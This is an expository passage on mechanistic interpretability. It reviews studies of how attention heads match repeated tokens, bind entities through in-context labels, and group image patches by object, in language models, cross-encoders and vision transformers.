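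Another approach keeps the standard transformer and changes only the embeddings. In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024) built each symbol's embedding from a learned part shared by all symbols, which marks it as a symbol, and a random part that distinguishes it from the others. This generalized to new symbols better than random renaming did. Here, new symbols can partly resemble one another without harm, because the model has learned from the start to tell symbols apart by their random parts.

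A large general-purpose model can do well without any of these changes. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, solved 99.73% of the five-symbol formulas in Işık and Li's test. But its answers depended on the symbols' names. When the researchers renamed all five symbols in every possible way and translated the answers back, almost every renaming gave a different answer. Most formulas have several correct solutions, so the model could give different answers and still score highly. The test used familiar letters, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would handle tokens it had never seen.

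In the architecture that guarantees independence from names, attention takes time proportional to the number of symbols. Memory use also grows with that number, from 1.9 GB for five symbols to 3.9 GB for ten in one test, so a program with hundreds of variables would take too much time and memory. The model also can't produce a variable name that isn't in the input, because it creates copies only for symbols that appear there.

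## Matching by token identity in pretrained models

Researchers can't choose what a head in a pretrained model compares, but they can examine its weights. If a head finds repeated tokens, each token should score highest with itself under the head's query-key matrix.

### Reading a match off the weights

Let $E$ be the matrix whose columns are the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying it through a head's query-key matrix gives

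$$M = E^T W_{QK}\, E .$$

The entry $M_{ab}$ is the match score of token $a$ as the query with token $b$ as the key. In a head that finds repeated tokens, the largest entry of each row lies on the diagonal. Only entries in the same row are comparable, because the softmax normalizes scores over the keys available to one query. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers usually report a summary, such as the share of rows whose largest entry is on the diagonal.

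The trace of $W_{QK}$ is a summary that takes less compute. It is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. If token vectors point in all directions equally often, the trace is proportional to how much higher, on average, a vector scores with itself than with an unrelated vector.

Both summaries can miss a real match. The hand-built induction head has $W_{QK} = cS^T$, where $S$ moves an identifier from the current-token subspace to the perpendicular previous-token subspace. The trace of $W_{QK}$ is zero, and so is every entry of $M$, because raw embeddings have nothing in the previous-token subspace. The diagonal appears only when the calculation includes the earlier head, as in $E^T W_{QK}\, S E = c E^T E$.

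Earlier layers matter even for a plain comparison of two tokens. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) deleted the original embeddings from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first feedforward layer had added its output. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later heads therefore seem to read a token's identity from that layer's output, which the paper calls the effective embedding, and the matrix $M$ should use it in place of $E$.

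Normalization changes the lengths of the vectors, so the calculation also has to rescale them. Rotary position encoding gives the head a different matrix for each distance between two tokens, so there is no single $M$. In real text, the vectors contain much more than the identity of one token.

A head's weights can suggest that it matches identical tokens, and interventions test whether it does so on real text. The most useful interventions change only the input to the head's queries or only the input to its keys, then recompute the attention and the model's answer.

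### Diagonals in GPT-2

The simplest evidence is the diagonal of $W_{QK}$. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show several pretrained GPT-2 heads whose diagonal entries are clearly larger than the other entries, an observation they credit to Trockman and Kolter (2023). Their figure shows the first 100 of 768 coordinates.

A GPT-2 head has 64 dimensions, so its query-key matrix can act as a multiple of the identity on at most a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. If the matrix is a projection onto a random subspace of that size, its diagonal entries average 1/12, about eight times the typical size of the others. A head that compares two tokens using the same 64-dimensional subspace for both should therefore have a visible diagonal. But that subspace could encode the token, its position or the topic, and the diagonal doesn't show which.

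The evidence that these diagonals are useful is also indirect. Pretraining helped on the template task of telling `pqp` from `pqq`, where `p` and `q` stand for arbitrary symbols. Boix-Adserà and colleagues say only that the diagonals might explain the advantage, but pretraining changes every other weight too. A more direct test would be to remove the diagonals from the pretrained model before fine-tuning.

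### Heads that find a repeated name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found heads in GPT-2 small that respond to repeated names. The researchers used the indirect object task described earlier, but in full English sentences. For example, after a clause about Mary and John going to the store, the words "John gave a drink to" should lead to "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

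Wang and colleagues used *path patching* to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on one sentence, but replaced what particular later heads received from an earlier head with what that head had output on a sentence with three unrelated names. Working backward from the output, they found two duplicate-token heads. At the second "John", these heads attend to the first and output its position. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it shifts attention away from John, so the model copies Mary.

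The duplicate-token heads apparently use the name to determine where to attend, but the later heads mostly use the position they pass on. Two induction heads do the same job by attending to the token after the first "John", and the researchers tested them together with the two duplicate-token heads. Replacing the four heads' outputs with outputs that signaled a different position reduced the preference for Mary by at least 88% as much as intervening on the heads that read them. Replacing them with outputs from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect.

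The duplicate-token heads also attended strongly to earlier copies of a token in random sequences, which have no grammatical cues. The model made more mistakes when both names occurred twice. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, the model wrongly preferred John 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause.

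Wang and colleagues did not check whether the query-key matrix gives equal tokens the highest score. McDougall and colleagues later checked this for one duplicate-token head. The matrix's diagonal entries, which score each token against itself, ranked high when both the query and the key were effective embeddings, as they should if the head tests for repeated tokens. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) evaluated the circuit on new forms of the sentence, including some that repeat the other name, and gave the duplicate-token heads the same role.

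The circuit as a whole is less certain. It reproduces 87% of the model's average preference for the right name, but Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The circuit therefore leaves out some of what the model does.

### Matching a prediction to an earlier word

McDougall and colleagues studied a different kind of match in the same model. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression.

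The identifier on the query side is therefore the token that the model is about to predict, and not the one it has just read. To test this in the weights, McDougall and colleagues used each token's output vector as the query and its effective embedding as the key:

$$M = U^T W_{QK}\, F ,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the output vectors and those of $F$ are the effective embeddings. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the largest entry in the row was on the diagonal. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, so a head that simply compares similar vectors might produce this result too. But with effective embeddings on both sides, the diagonal stood out much less. The head had learned to compare two different codes for a token. Most heads do neither. For the heads that copy the name in Wang and colleagues' sentences, the diagonal entry's median rank was never better than 561.

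The 95.72% figure describes an artificial case in which each vector contains only one token. McDougall and colleagues tested the same comparison on real text by recomputing the head's attention using only the part of the query that lies along each candidate token's output vector. This preserved only 25% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Allowing related word forms and adding two fitted numbers for each token raised the figure to 61%.

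The keys had a similar problem. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the key of a strongly attended token to its effective embedding, the token's attention weight typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. It fell by 0.06 when they used the vector that the earlier layers produce for the token without its context. Some of the match therefore depends on information that the weights test leaves out. On the query side, that information comes largely from the same earlier heads that write the predicted token, but the researchers don't know what it represents.

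The evidence supports the description of what the head does better than the description of how it matches tokens. McDougall and colleagues kept only the head's attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and only its suppression of those tokens, which preserved 76.9% of its effect. But they selected these tokens using the model's predictions, not the query-key matrix, so the result provides little evidence about how the head finds them.

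When applied to every head in GPT-2 medium, the weights test also found two of the three heads that most strongly lower the score of the correct name in Wang and colleagues' task. The Pythia models showed copy suppression too, though more weakly. They have separate input and output vectors, so copy suppression does not require shared ones.

### Heads that compare a search query with a document

More recently, researchers have looked for matching heads in cross-encoders, which are ranking models that process a search query and a document together to estimate the document's relevance. A search engine typically finds candidates with a faster method, then ranks them with a cross-encoder.

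Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025) studied MonoBERT, a ranking model based on BERT, in *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*. Some heads in its early and middle layers matched words in the query with the same words in the document, while later heads seemed to match words with related meanings. Blocking all attention in one direction between the two texts only slightly reduced ranking quality. The full model scored 0.81, and a random order scored 0.48. The model scored 0.79 when document tokens couldn't attend to the query, and 0.80 when query tokens couldn't attend to the document.

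Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* They found that the matching heads work in both directions, so one direction can probably make up for the loss of the other. They tested three models on the kind of data used in training and on six further datasets, from medical to financial questions.

For each head, Vast and colleagues recorded how strongly query tokens attended to their best match in the document, how concentrated this attention was, and how much of it went to an identical token. They then compared relevant documents with random ones. The table lists the heads they singled out, by layer and head number.

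| Model | Layers | Match identical tokens | Match different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 12 | 4/9, 7/9 | 9/2 |
| MonoBERT-base | 12 | 3/0, 4/3 | 8/2, 9/9 |
| MonoBERT-large | 24 | 11/13, 15/13 | 15/9, 17/9 |

The comparison with random documents exaggerates the evidence for exact matching. A random document rarely contains the words of the query, so even a head that matches on meaning would attend to more identical tokens in a relevant document. A better control is an irrelevant document that shares words with the query. The same patterns appeared with this control, but they were weaker, and the two exact-match heads of MonoBERT-large no longer stood out. Vast and colleagues say that shared words trick these heads, but a head that only tests whether two words are the same should respond to shared words whether or not the document is relevant.

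Many of these heads matter to the ranking. A gradient-based estimate ranked the heads in each model by importance, and the top ten included six that the attention analysis had highlighted in MiniLM, four in MonoBERT-base and five in MonoBERT-large. Two of the four in MonoBERT-base seem to attend across the texts more when the document is irrelevant, so they may not detect matches. Lu and colleagues had classified eight of MiniLM's top ten as matching heads in earlier path-patching experiments.

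The two cross-encoder studies also looked for the match in the weights. A token in BERT can attend to itself, and under a plain equality test it would usually be its own best match. The head therefore needs something that directs attention to the other text. Vast and colleagues write a query token's vector as $\bar q + x_i$ and a document token's as $\bar d + y_j$, plus a remainder. Here $\bar q$ and $\bar d$ are the averages for each kind of text, and $x_i$ and $y_j$ represent the word. When document token $j$ attends to query token $i$, the score is roughly

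$$\bar d^T W_{QK}\, \bar q \;+\; y_j^T W_{QK}\, x_i .$$

The first term can favor the other text, and the second can favor the same word. To measure the first effect, the 2025 study subtracts $\bar d^T W_{QK}\, \bar d$, the corresponding score for a key in the document's own text. The 2026 study uses the opposite orientation for the matrix, so its formula, taken literally, compares two queries' scores for the same key, which the softmax never does.

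For the second term, both studies decompose the query-key matrix as $W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^T$ and compute $\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k \cdot v_k$, which is large when the matrix pairs each direction with itself. This sum equals the trace of $W_{QK}$. Matching heads tended to score high on both measures, but some did not. Those heads may compare two different codes, as head 10.7 of GPT-2 does, and the trace could then be small even for a perfect match.

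### Splitting a match score into features

The trace and the diagonal give one number for each head or token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split an individual match score into parts. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "first name". If the vectors at the query and the key are

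$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i + r, \qquad y = \sum_j b_j f_j + s,$$

where $r$ and $s$ are whatever the features don't capture, the match score is

$$x^T W_{QK}\, y = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, f_i^T W_{QK} f_j + \text{terms with } r \text{ or } s .$$

Each term of the sum corresponds to one feature at the query and one at the key, so sorting the terms by size shows which feature pairs contribute most to the score.

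Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The first sentence of one test text is about visiting Aunt Sally, and the second breaks off at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues it with "Sally". In the standard account, an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" because the position of "Sally" holds a record that the previous token was "Aunt". An earlier group of heads did copy this information forward. But the heads that then attended to "Sally" seemed to attend more strongly both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles.

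To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in the 3% to 10% of heads that carried most of the information. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, removing the features from fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, presumably because the other heads otherwise compensate.

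A longer name gave clearer evidence of a match on the word itself. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the "Mary" feature at the query interacted with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles at both tokens interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak, so the score added up at least two independent comparisons, like the hand-built head that matches both color and shape.

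The method explains the score of one key, but attention depends on how that score compares with the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every key, but they still have to look by hand for the contributions that kept attention away from the wrong keys. They also left out the effect of position, which could affect which of two earlier mentions of an aunt receives more attention. Because the decomposition relies on features, it can't separate different kinds of information combined in a single feature.

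Some heads in the same model checked whether two different things fit together. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, "concordance" heads attended from "yellow" to "banana". When "red" replaced "yellow", "discordance" heads attended from "red" to "banana" instead. When the researchers added a "red" feature to the queries of these heads and reduced a "yellow" one, the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

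The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. The concordance heads match "yellow" with "banana", which are neither the same word nor the same kind of thing, so a positive trace doesn't show that a head tests for equal tokens. Perhaps the features for "yellow" and "banana" share a direction for yellowness, and the head compares tokens along that direction.

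### The same word or a similar meaning

Most of this evidence doesn't settle whether a head tests for the same word or for a similar meaning. A word is closest in meaning to itself, so both kinds of head would have the largest scores on the diagonal and would attend to repeated tokens in a random sequence. The second-largest score in each row is more informative, because a head that tests for the same word should give all other words about equally low scores, while one that tests for similar meaning should give higher scores to more similar words.

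A dot product measures degrees of similarity, but a softmax can hide this. Suppose a word has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.52 with a related word and 0 with unrelated words, and these scores are multiplied by 11.5 before the softmax. If the text contains both the exact word and the related one, the exact word gets about 250 times as much attention, and the head seems to test for exact equality. If the exact word is missing and the other 999 keys are unrelated, the related word gets 28% of the attention, and the head seems to match on meaning, although its weights are the same. An experiment should therefore remove the exact word or measure the scores before the softmax.

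Copy suppression looks partly graded. In 42% of cases with substantial attention, the attended token was among the ten that head 10.7 suppressed most, but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as "prison" for "prisons". These percentages measure what the head writes after it finds a match, not the match itself. The evidence about the match is that results improved from 25% to 61% when McDougall and colleagues included related forms in the query, but the numbers fitted for each token could also have contributed to the improvement.

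The cross-encoders seem to have both exact-matching and semantic-matching heads, with the exact-matching heads mostly in earlier layers. However, Vast and colleagues count any two different tokens as a semantic match, so "drive" and "driving" fall in the same category as "car" and "automobile". A simpler explanation for the layer order is that early vectors mainly encode the word and later ones its meaning in context. The same dot product would then match words in early layers and meanings in late ones, because the vectors differ and not because the heads compare them differently.

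In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single attention score combined a match on token identity with a match on category. Pairing "Mary" with "token after Mary" is close to an exact match, while "name of aunt or uncle" applies to any aunt. A text with only one aunt can't show which match the model needs. If the text also mentioned an Aunt Jane Lee, the category features should favor "Sue" and "Lee" about equally, and only the match on "Mary" could select "Sue". Removing that match should then make the model confuse the two aunts.

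Words with two meanings and pairs of synonyms would allow a more general test. A head that matches tokens should give a high score to the pair "bank" (of a river) and "bank" (on a high street), and a low score to "car" and "automobile". A head that matches meanings should do the opposite.

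## Matching by labels assigned in context in pretrained models

Suppose a prompt places a toy in box B and some medicine in box A, then asks which box holds the medicine. A model can match the second "medicine" to the first, but the answer is at a different token, "A". As with variable names, an earlier head could copy "medicine" forward to "A" for a later head to match. That doesn't work for the question "What is in box A?", because "medicine" comes before "A" and its vector can't contain the box's letter. A model can instead link the two tokens by assigning both the same label as it processes the prompt, for example one that marks them as members of the second pair.

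### Binding labels

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt looked for such labels in the 2023 language models LLaMA and Pythia. In a typical text, Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob lived in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lived. If the model uses labels, the vectors at "France" should contain the country, a label paired with the one at "Alice", and nothing else that affects the answer.

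They first replaced one token's vectors in every layer with vectors from a text about other people and countries, while holding the vectors at later tokens fixed. Replacing the vectors at Alice's country made the model connect her with the new country and didn't affect its answer about Bob. When they also replaced the vectors at Alice's name, the model connected the new name with the new country, and its predictions for a question about Alice were nearly uniform.

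Next they changed the vectors' apparent positions. Rotary encoding applies position inside each head, so a researcher can move a vector without altering its contents. Exchanging the positions of the two names hardly changed the answers. Exchanging the countries' positions had a small effect, because the model somewhat favored later countries regardless of which person the question was about. The model therefore doesn't pair names with countries by their positions in the text. It could still use order of mention, since a label for "second pair" is part of the vector and moves with it.

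The labels behave as if the model simply adds them. For the $k$-th pair, the vectors are roughly

$$x_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b_k, \qquad x_{\text{country}} = g(\text{country}) + b'_k .$$

The two versions of a label, $b_k$ and $b'_k$, can differ, because query and key weights can line them up. Feng and Steinhardt could not measure a label by itself, but they could estimate the difference between two. Averaged over 500 texts, the difference between the vectors of second and first names is about $b_2 - b_1$, because the names themselves average out. Adding this difference to the first name and subtracting it from the second exchanges their labels. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b then answered according to the original text:

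| Change | Question about first name | Question about second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' labels | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

Guessing between two countries would give 50%, so an accuracy near zero means the model consistently chose the other person's country. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. When a larger model had to find someone's city and then use a second fact about whoever lived there, exchanging one set of labels also lowered accuracy, from about 76% to 26%, and exchanging both sets restored it.

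To study the space between labels, the researchers gave both pairs the same label, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added combinations of the measured differences. Many combinations worked as labels, including some with negative coefficients. The model confused nearby labels but distinguished distant ones. So a name and a country count as bound when their labels are closer than the alternatives, even if the labels aren't identical. A dot product between labels would behave this way.

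Labels from one task often worked in another. With three pairs, labels from a task that lists all the names before all the countries gave 87% accuracy on the original task, compared with 88% for the original task's own labels. The labels therefore don't depend on a name and its country sharing a sentence. Labels from a task about colored shapes gave 71%, and random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing.

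The one exception was a multiple-choice task in which each answer letter came before an option, as in "A: Positive" and "C: Negative". Copying the vectors at the end of each option from a text with the letters exchanged was almost enough to change the model's choice, even though the tokens at those positions were the same in both texts. The option's vector apparently contained the letter itself, so a separate label was unnecessary.

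These models are old, and most of the texts had only two or three pairs. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt continued searching for the binding subspace in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). Other researchers asked what the labels encode. Order of mention explained the answers well in short texts, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that it explained them much less well in two studies with seven groups.

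### Order, word or direct reference

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. As described earlier, they copied the final token's vector between runs so that each possible identifier would lead to a different answer. They compared three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the final token carries | Where it matters most |
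|---|---|---|
| Positional | the group's place in the list | first and last groups |
| Lexical | the word in the question | middle groups, when the answer comes last in its group |
| Reflexive | a direct reference to the answer | middle groups, when the answer comes first in its group |

With 20 groups, position in the list almost completely determined the answer at either end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one at the copied position, so the model still had approximate information about position. When the answer was in the middle of a group of three, the model used both the word and the direct reference.

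The direct reference is useful for a question like "Who loves tea?" after "Tim loves tea", even though a model that can refer to the answer would seem to have found it already. The vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later, so a head can't find "Tim" by looking for that word. Instead, the model seems to copy a reference to "Tim" forward to the first "tea". The "tea" in the question picks up this reference and passes it to the final token, which uses it to find "Tim". The first lookup matches a repeated word, and the second matches a reference to the token it came from.

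Experiments that block attention support this account. When the answer came first, preventing the question's word from attending to its earlier copy and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later, accuracy was still 90% with the question's word prevented from attending to any of the listed items, so in that case the word itself is enough to start the search.

The researchers also had to show that the copied vector contained a reference to the answer and not the answer itself. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first text. Copying the vector just before the model retrieved its answer did not make the model output "cod", presumably because the reference had nothing to point to. Copying the vector one layer later did make the model output "cod".

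To measure how much each mechanism contributes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores that the model gives the possible answers. The score of the answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, N(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R] ,$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms indicate. A bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve, $N$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, and the weights of the other two terms also depend on place. The next table gives the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities for the smallest Gemma model, where 1 means that they are identical:

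| Formula | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the word | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the direct reference | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The older account, in which the model uses only the exact position in the list, scored about 0.44, lower than a uniform guess. However, this comparison heavily penalizes it for putting all its probability on one group. Much of the improvement comes from letting position be approximate.

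The formula describes a conflict that Gur-Arieh and colleagues created among the three mechanisms. In an ordinary prompt, all three indicate the same group, and when the researchers made two of them agree, the model consistently gave the answer those two indicated. An approximate position can therefore help by favoring the right part of the list, while the word or the direct reference selects the exact group.

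With about 10,000 tokens of unrelated sentences between the groups, the word had less effect, and position became almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

Labels based on order of mention cause a different problem when objects move. If the toy later moves from box B to box A, its original label still matches box B. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from internal vectors, on texts in which the boxes' contents change. In Llama 3.1-70B, the probes did not find a consistent record of the overall state in the final token's vector. Such a model may keep information about each change at the token that describes it and look up the relevant changes when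 it has to answer.

### Labels inside attention heads

Lee and colleagues studied the heads that compare the labels by applying their contrastive covariance method to Llama 3.1-8B. The method compares keys that differ in only one feature. Each of their 3,000 prompts placed nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held a given object. They studied nine heads that attended from the final token to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

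To test the effect of order, they compared the key of the box in the queried object's place with the keys of boxes in other places. The queried object was always the same word, so its identity could not explain the difference. To test the effect of the word, they replaced an object throughout a prompt (for example, "jam" with "pen") and compared the keys of its box in the two versions, keeping the place and the box's letter the same.

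The order feature usually had rank 2 or 3, and the word feature had rank 9 or 10. These ranks did not keep rising as more objects were used to find the features. In both subspaces, queries and keys for the same place or word aligned.

This difference in rank may help explain why position is less precise than the word. As with the codes for 1,024 names, fewer dimensions leave less room between labels. The ranks don't show how the labels are arranged, but if 20 unit-length order labels were evenly spaced around a circle, each label's dot product with its nearest neighbors would be 0.95, only 0.05 less than with itself. For perpendicular labels, that gap is 1. Labels along an arc would also fit the better results at the ends of the list, because the first and last labels each have only one close neighbor.

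Lee and colleagues then swapped parts of the keys between the right box and a randomly chosen one in 1,000 new prompts. Swapping either the order part or the word part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect. The prompts asked about objects they hadn't used to find the order subspace, so that subspace isn't tied to particular words. They ran the same kind of intervention on Qwen 3-4B but didn't report the ranks of the subspaces.

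The same subspaces can divide up a match score. If $q$ is the query and $k_j$ is the key of box $j$, then

$$q \cdot k_j = q_{\text{order}} \cdot k_j + q_{\text{word}} \cdot k_j + q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k_j ,$$

where $q_{\text{rest}}$ is the part of the query outside both subspaces. In the one prompt that Lee and colleagues show in detail, the word contributed more than the order, and a visible part of the score remained unexplained. The order term also favored one wrong box and the word term another, errors that are easy to miss once the softmax has concentrated the attention on one key.

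One example doesn't establish how much of the score these features usually explain. The division also depends on which subspace is calculated first, because any direction the two share counts toward order. It would be more useful to measure how much of the margin between the right box and the highest-scoring wrong one these features explain. An unexplained term affects which box scores highest only if it differs between boxes, and then even a small one can matter when the scores are close. The reflexive mechanism could be part of the unexplained score, but it should matter little here because the box always comes after its object.

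### Patches of the same object

Vision transformers offer another test, because they divide an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. If a photograph contains two zebras, a label for "zebra" can't show which head belongs with which legs. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to tell from the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches whether they belong to the same object. It computes

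$$\sigma\big(x^T W_1^T W_2\, y + b\big) ,$$

where $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability. Apart from the constant $b$, the score has the same form as a head's match score, but the researchers trained $W_1$ and $W_2$ on images with labeled objects.

On the large version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs of patches. Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6%. A probe that only added up evidence from the two patches did worse, as did one that first assigned each patch to an object identity and then compared the assignments.

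Two patches of one object are usually close together and always belong to the same class, so a probe can score well without recognizing individual objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes on DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. For large objects in DINOv3, the probe's estimated probability that two patches of the same object belonged together fell from 0.74 for nearby patches to 0.50 for distant ones.

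The signal leveled off at long distances instead of falling to zero, and what remained seemed to reflect the object's class. The probes recognized two separate objects as different 12 to 13 percentage points less often when both belonged to the same class. A classifier based on simple vector similarity had a gap of only about 5 or 6 points.

Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, removed both cues and tested the heads' own query and key weights in eight vision transformers. They compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same class in the same image, with the same distance and direction between the patches. They chose the best head on 102 images and tested it on 1,414 others. Their measure is the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance. If the pairs were not matched for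 distance and direction, distance alone would score 0.79.

The next table compares these results with those of the trained probe. CLIP learned from images with captions, MAE learned to fill in hidden patches, and the supervised model learned from labeled images.

| Model | Trained probe, accuracy on ordinary pairs | Head's query-key score, matched pairs | Similarity of residual streams, matched pairs |
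|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.5% | 0.690 | 0.565 |
| Supervised | 84.2% | 0.609 | 0.594 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.728 | 0.611 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 0.742 | 0.610 |

In all eight models, the query-key score separated objects better than the similarity of the patches' residual streams or values did. But the score was far from perfect, and in the supervised model its advantage was slight.

MAE had the weakest result with the probe but the strongest of these four with its own head. The probe tests used different images and pairs, and larger versions of every model in the table except DINOv2, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Still, poor probe accuracy doesn't show that a model can't compare objects. The head computes its score from the residual stream, so a probe of sufficient rank at the same layer could have learned the same comparison, apart from normalization. MAE's probe did best near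 the start of the network, whereas the selected head was in the last of its 12 layers.

### How a vision head keeps two zebras apart

The selected heads do not seem to compare two labels directly. Sabri and colleagues computed the average location each patch attends to, which they call its address. Patches of the same object tended to have nearby addresses even when they looked different. For different body parts in DINOv2, address distance separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs with a score of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for residual stream similarity.

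When an image contained two identical copies of a zebra, each copy had its own address, so appearance can't be the identifier. Moving one copy moved its address by 4.68 patches on average and the other copy's address by 0.98.

They traced the addresses to position information in the keys. In the DINOv2 head, a quadratic function of row and column explained 91% of the variation in the average key across positions. A query's dot products with the function's five non-constant terms determine the region the query favors. These five numbers alone separated objects better than the full query-key score did (0.823 to 0.690). The average location predicted from them explained 62% of the variation in the actual addresses.

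To test whether the numbers control attention, Sabri and colleagues replaced the five numbers in the query of a patch on one person with those from a patch on another person. Attention to the second person minus attention to the first rose from −0.50 to 0.22, while changes of the same size that left the five numbers unchanged had almost no effect. Results were similar in most of the other models, but in the supervised model the selected head still favored the first person.

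Two patches on the same zebra have similar queries because both queries select the same region. A researcher who groups patches by their queries can use this similarity like a shared identifier, but the head compares each query with the position part of the keys, not with the other query. The similarity depends on earlier layers having computed which region each patch should attend to.

### A readable label and a head that uses it

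A probe can show that information about shared identity is present, but not that any head uses it. Attention weights in the middle layers of DINOv2 correlated with the probe's scores at only 0.16 and 0.20, though Li and colleagues point out that attention has many other functions. When they shuffled the part of the vectors that the probe uses among the patches of each image, DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. The later layers therefore depend on something in that part of the vectors, which may contain more than object identity.

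The probe can also fail to separate objects that an attention head still distinguishes. In a test image with identical red cars, the probe separated the cars in the middle layers of the large DINOv2 model but grouped them together in layers near the top. Sabri and colleagues found that a head in layer 10 of 12 in a smaller DINOv2 model distinguished between identical zebras.

Changing a head's attention doesn't show that the rest of the model depends on it. After the edit to one query in DINOv2, two later heads moved slightly toward the second person but still favored the first. The edit redirected one head without changing which person the network treated the patch as part of. Lee and colleagues measured where attention went in their binding experiments, but not which box the model named. Feng and Steinhardt changed the model's answers, as did Gur-Arieh and colleagues, but neither group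 isolated the heads responsible. Swapping only the label parts of the keys in the heads Lee and colleagues studied, then checking the model's answer, would connect the two kinds of evidence.

### Why arbitrary labels are hard to find

Many methods for studying neural networks look for directions that mean the same thing in every text, which works well for categories. When Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out all the fruits or all the animals in a list, each category had rank 1, so a single direction was enough. Order labels such as "second pair" are also fairly easy to find, because they mean the same thing in different texts. Averaging over texts with different names therefore averages out the names and keeps the label.

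Suppose instead that a model gives each pair a random unit vector $u$ in $d$ dimensions, chosen anew for every text. The average of $u$ over many texts is zero, so the averaging method finds nothing. A classifier with a fixed list of labels doesn't help either, because the same direction could mark Alice in one text and a box in another. The only thing that stays constant is that two tokens share the vector. Averages of products can detect this, since

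$$\mathbb{E}[u] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u\,u^T] = \tfrac{1}{d} I .$$

The contrastive covariance method averages products of queries and keys, so it could find such labels. This may also partly explain why the probe that compared patches directly did better than the one that first assigned each patch an identity.

Kamath and colleagues split match scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku into contributions from pairs of features. This method could miss an arbitrary label even if the label's subspace were known. If the label is spread over ten perpendicular features, each matching pair contributes only a tenth of the label's score on average. A list of the largest contributions might then include none of these pairs, even though their combined contribution determines which token gets the attention.

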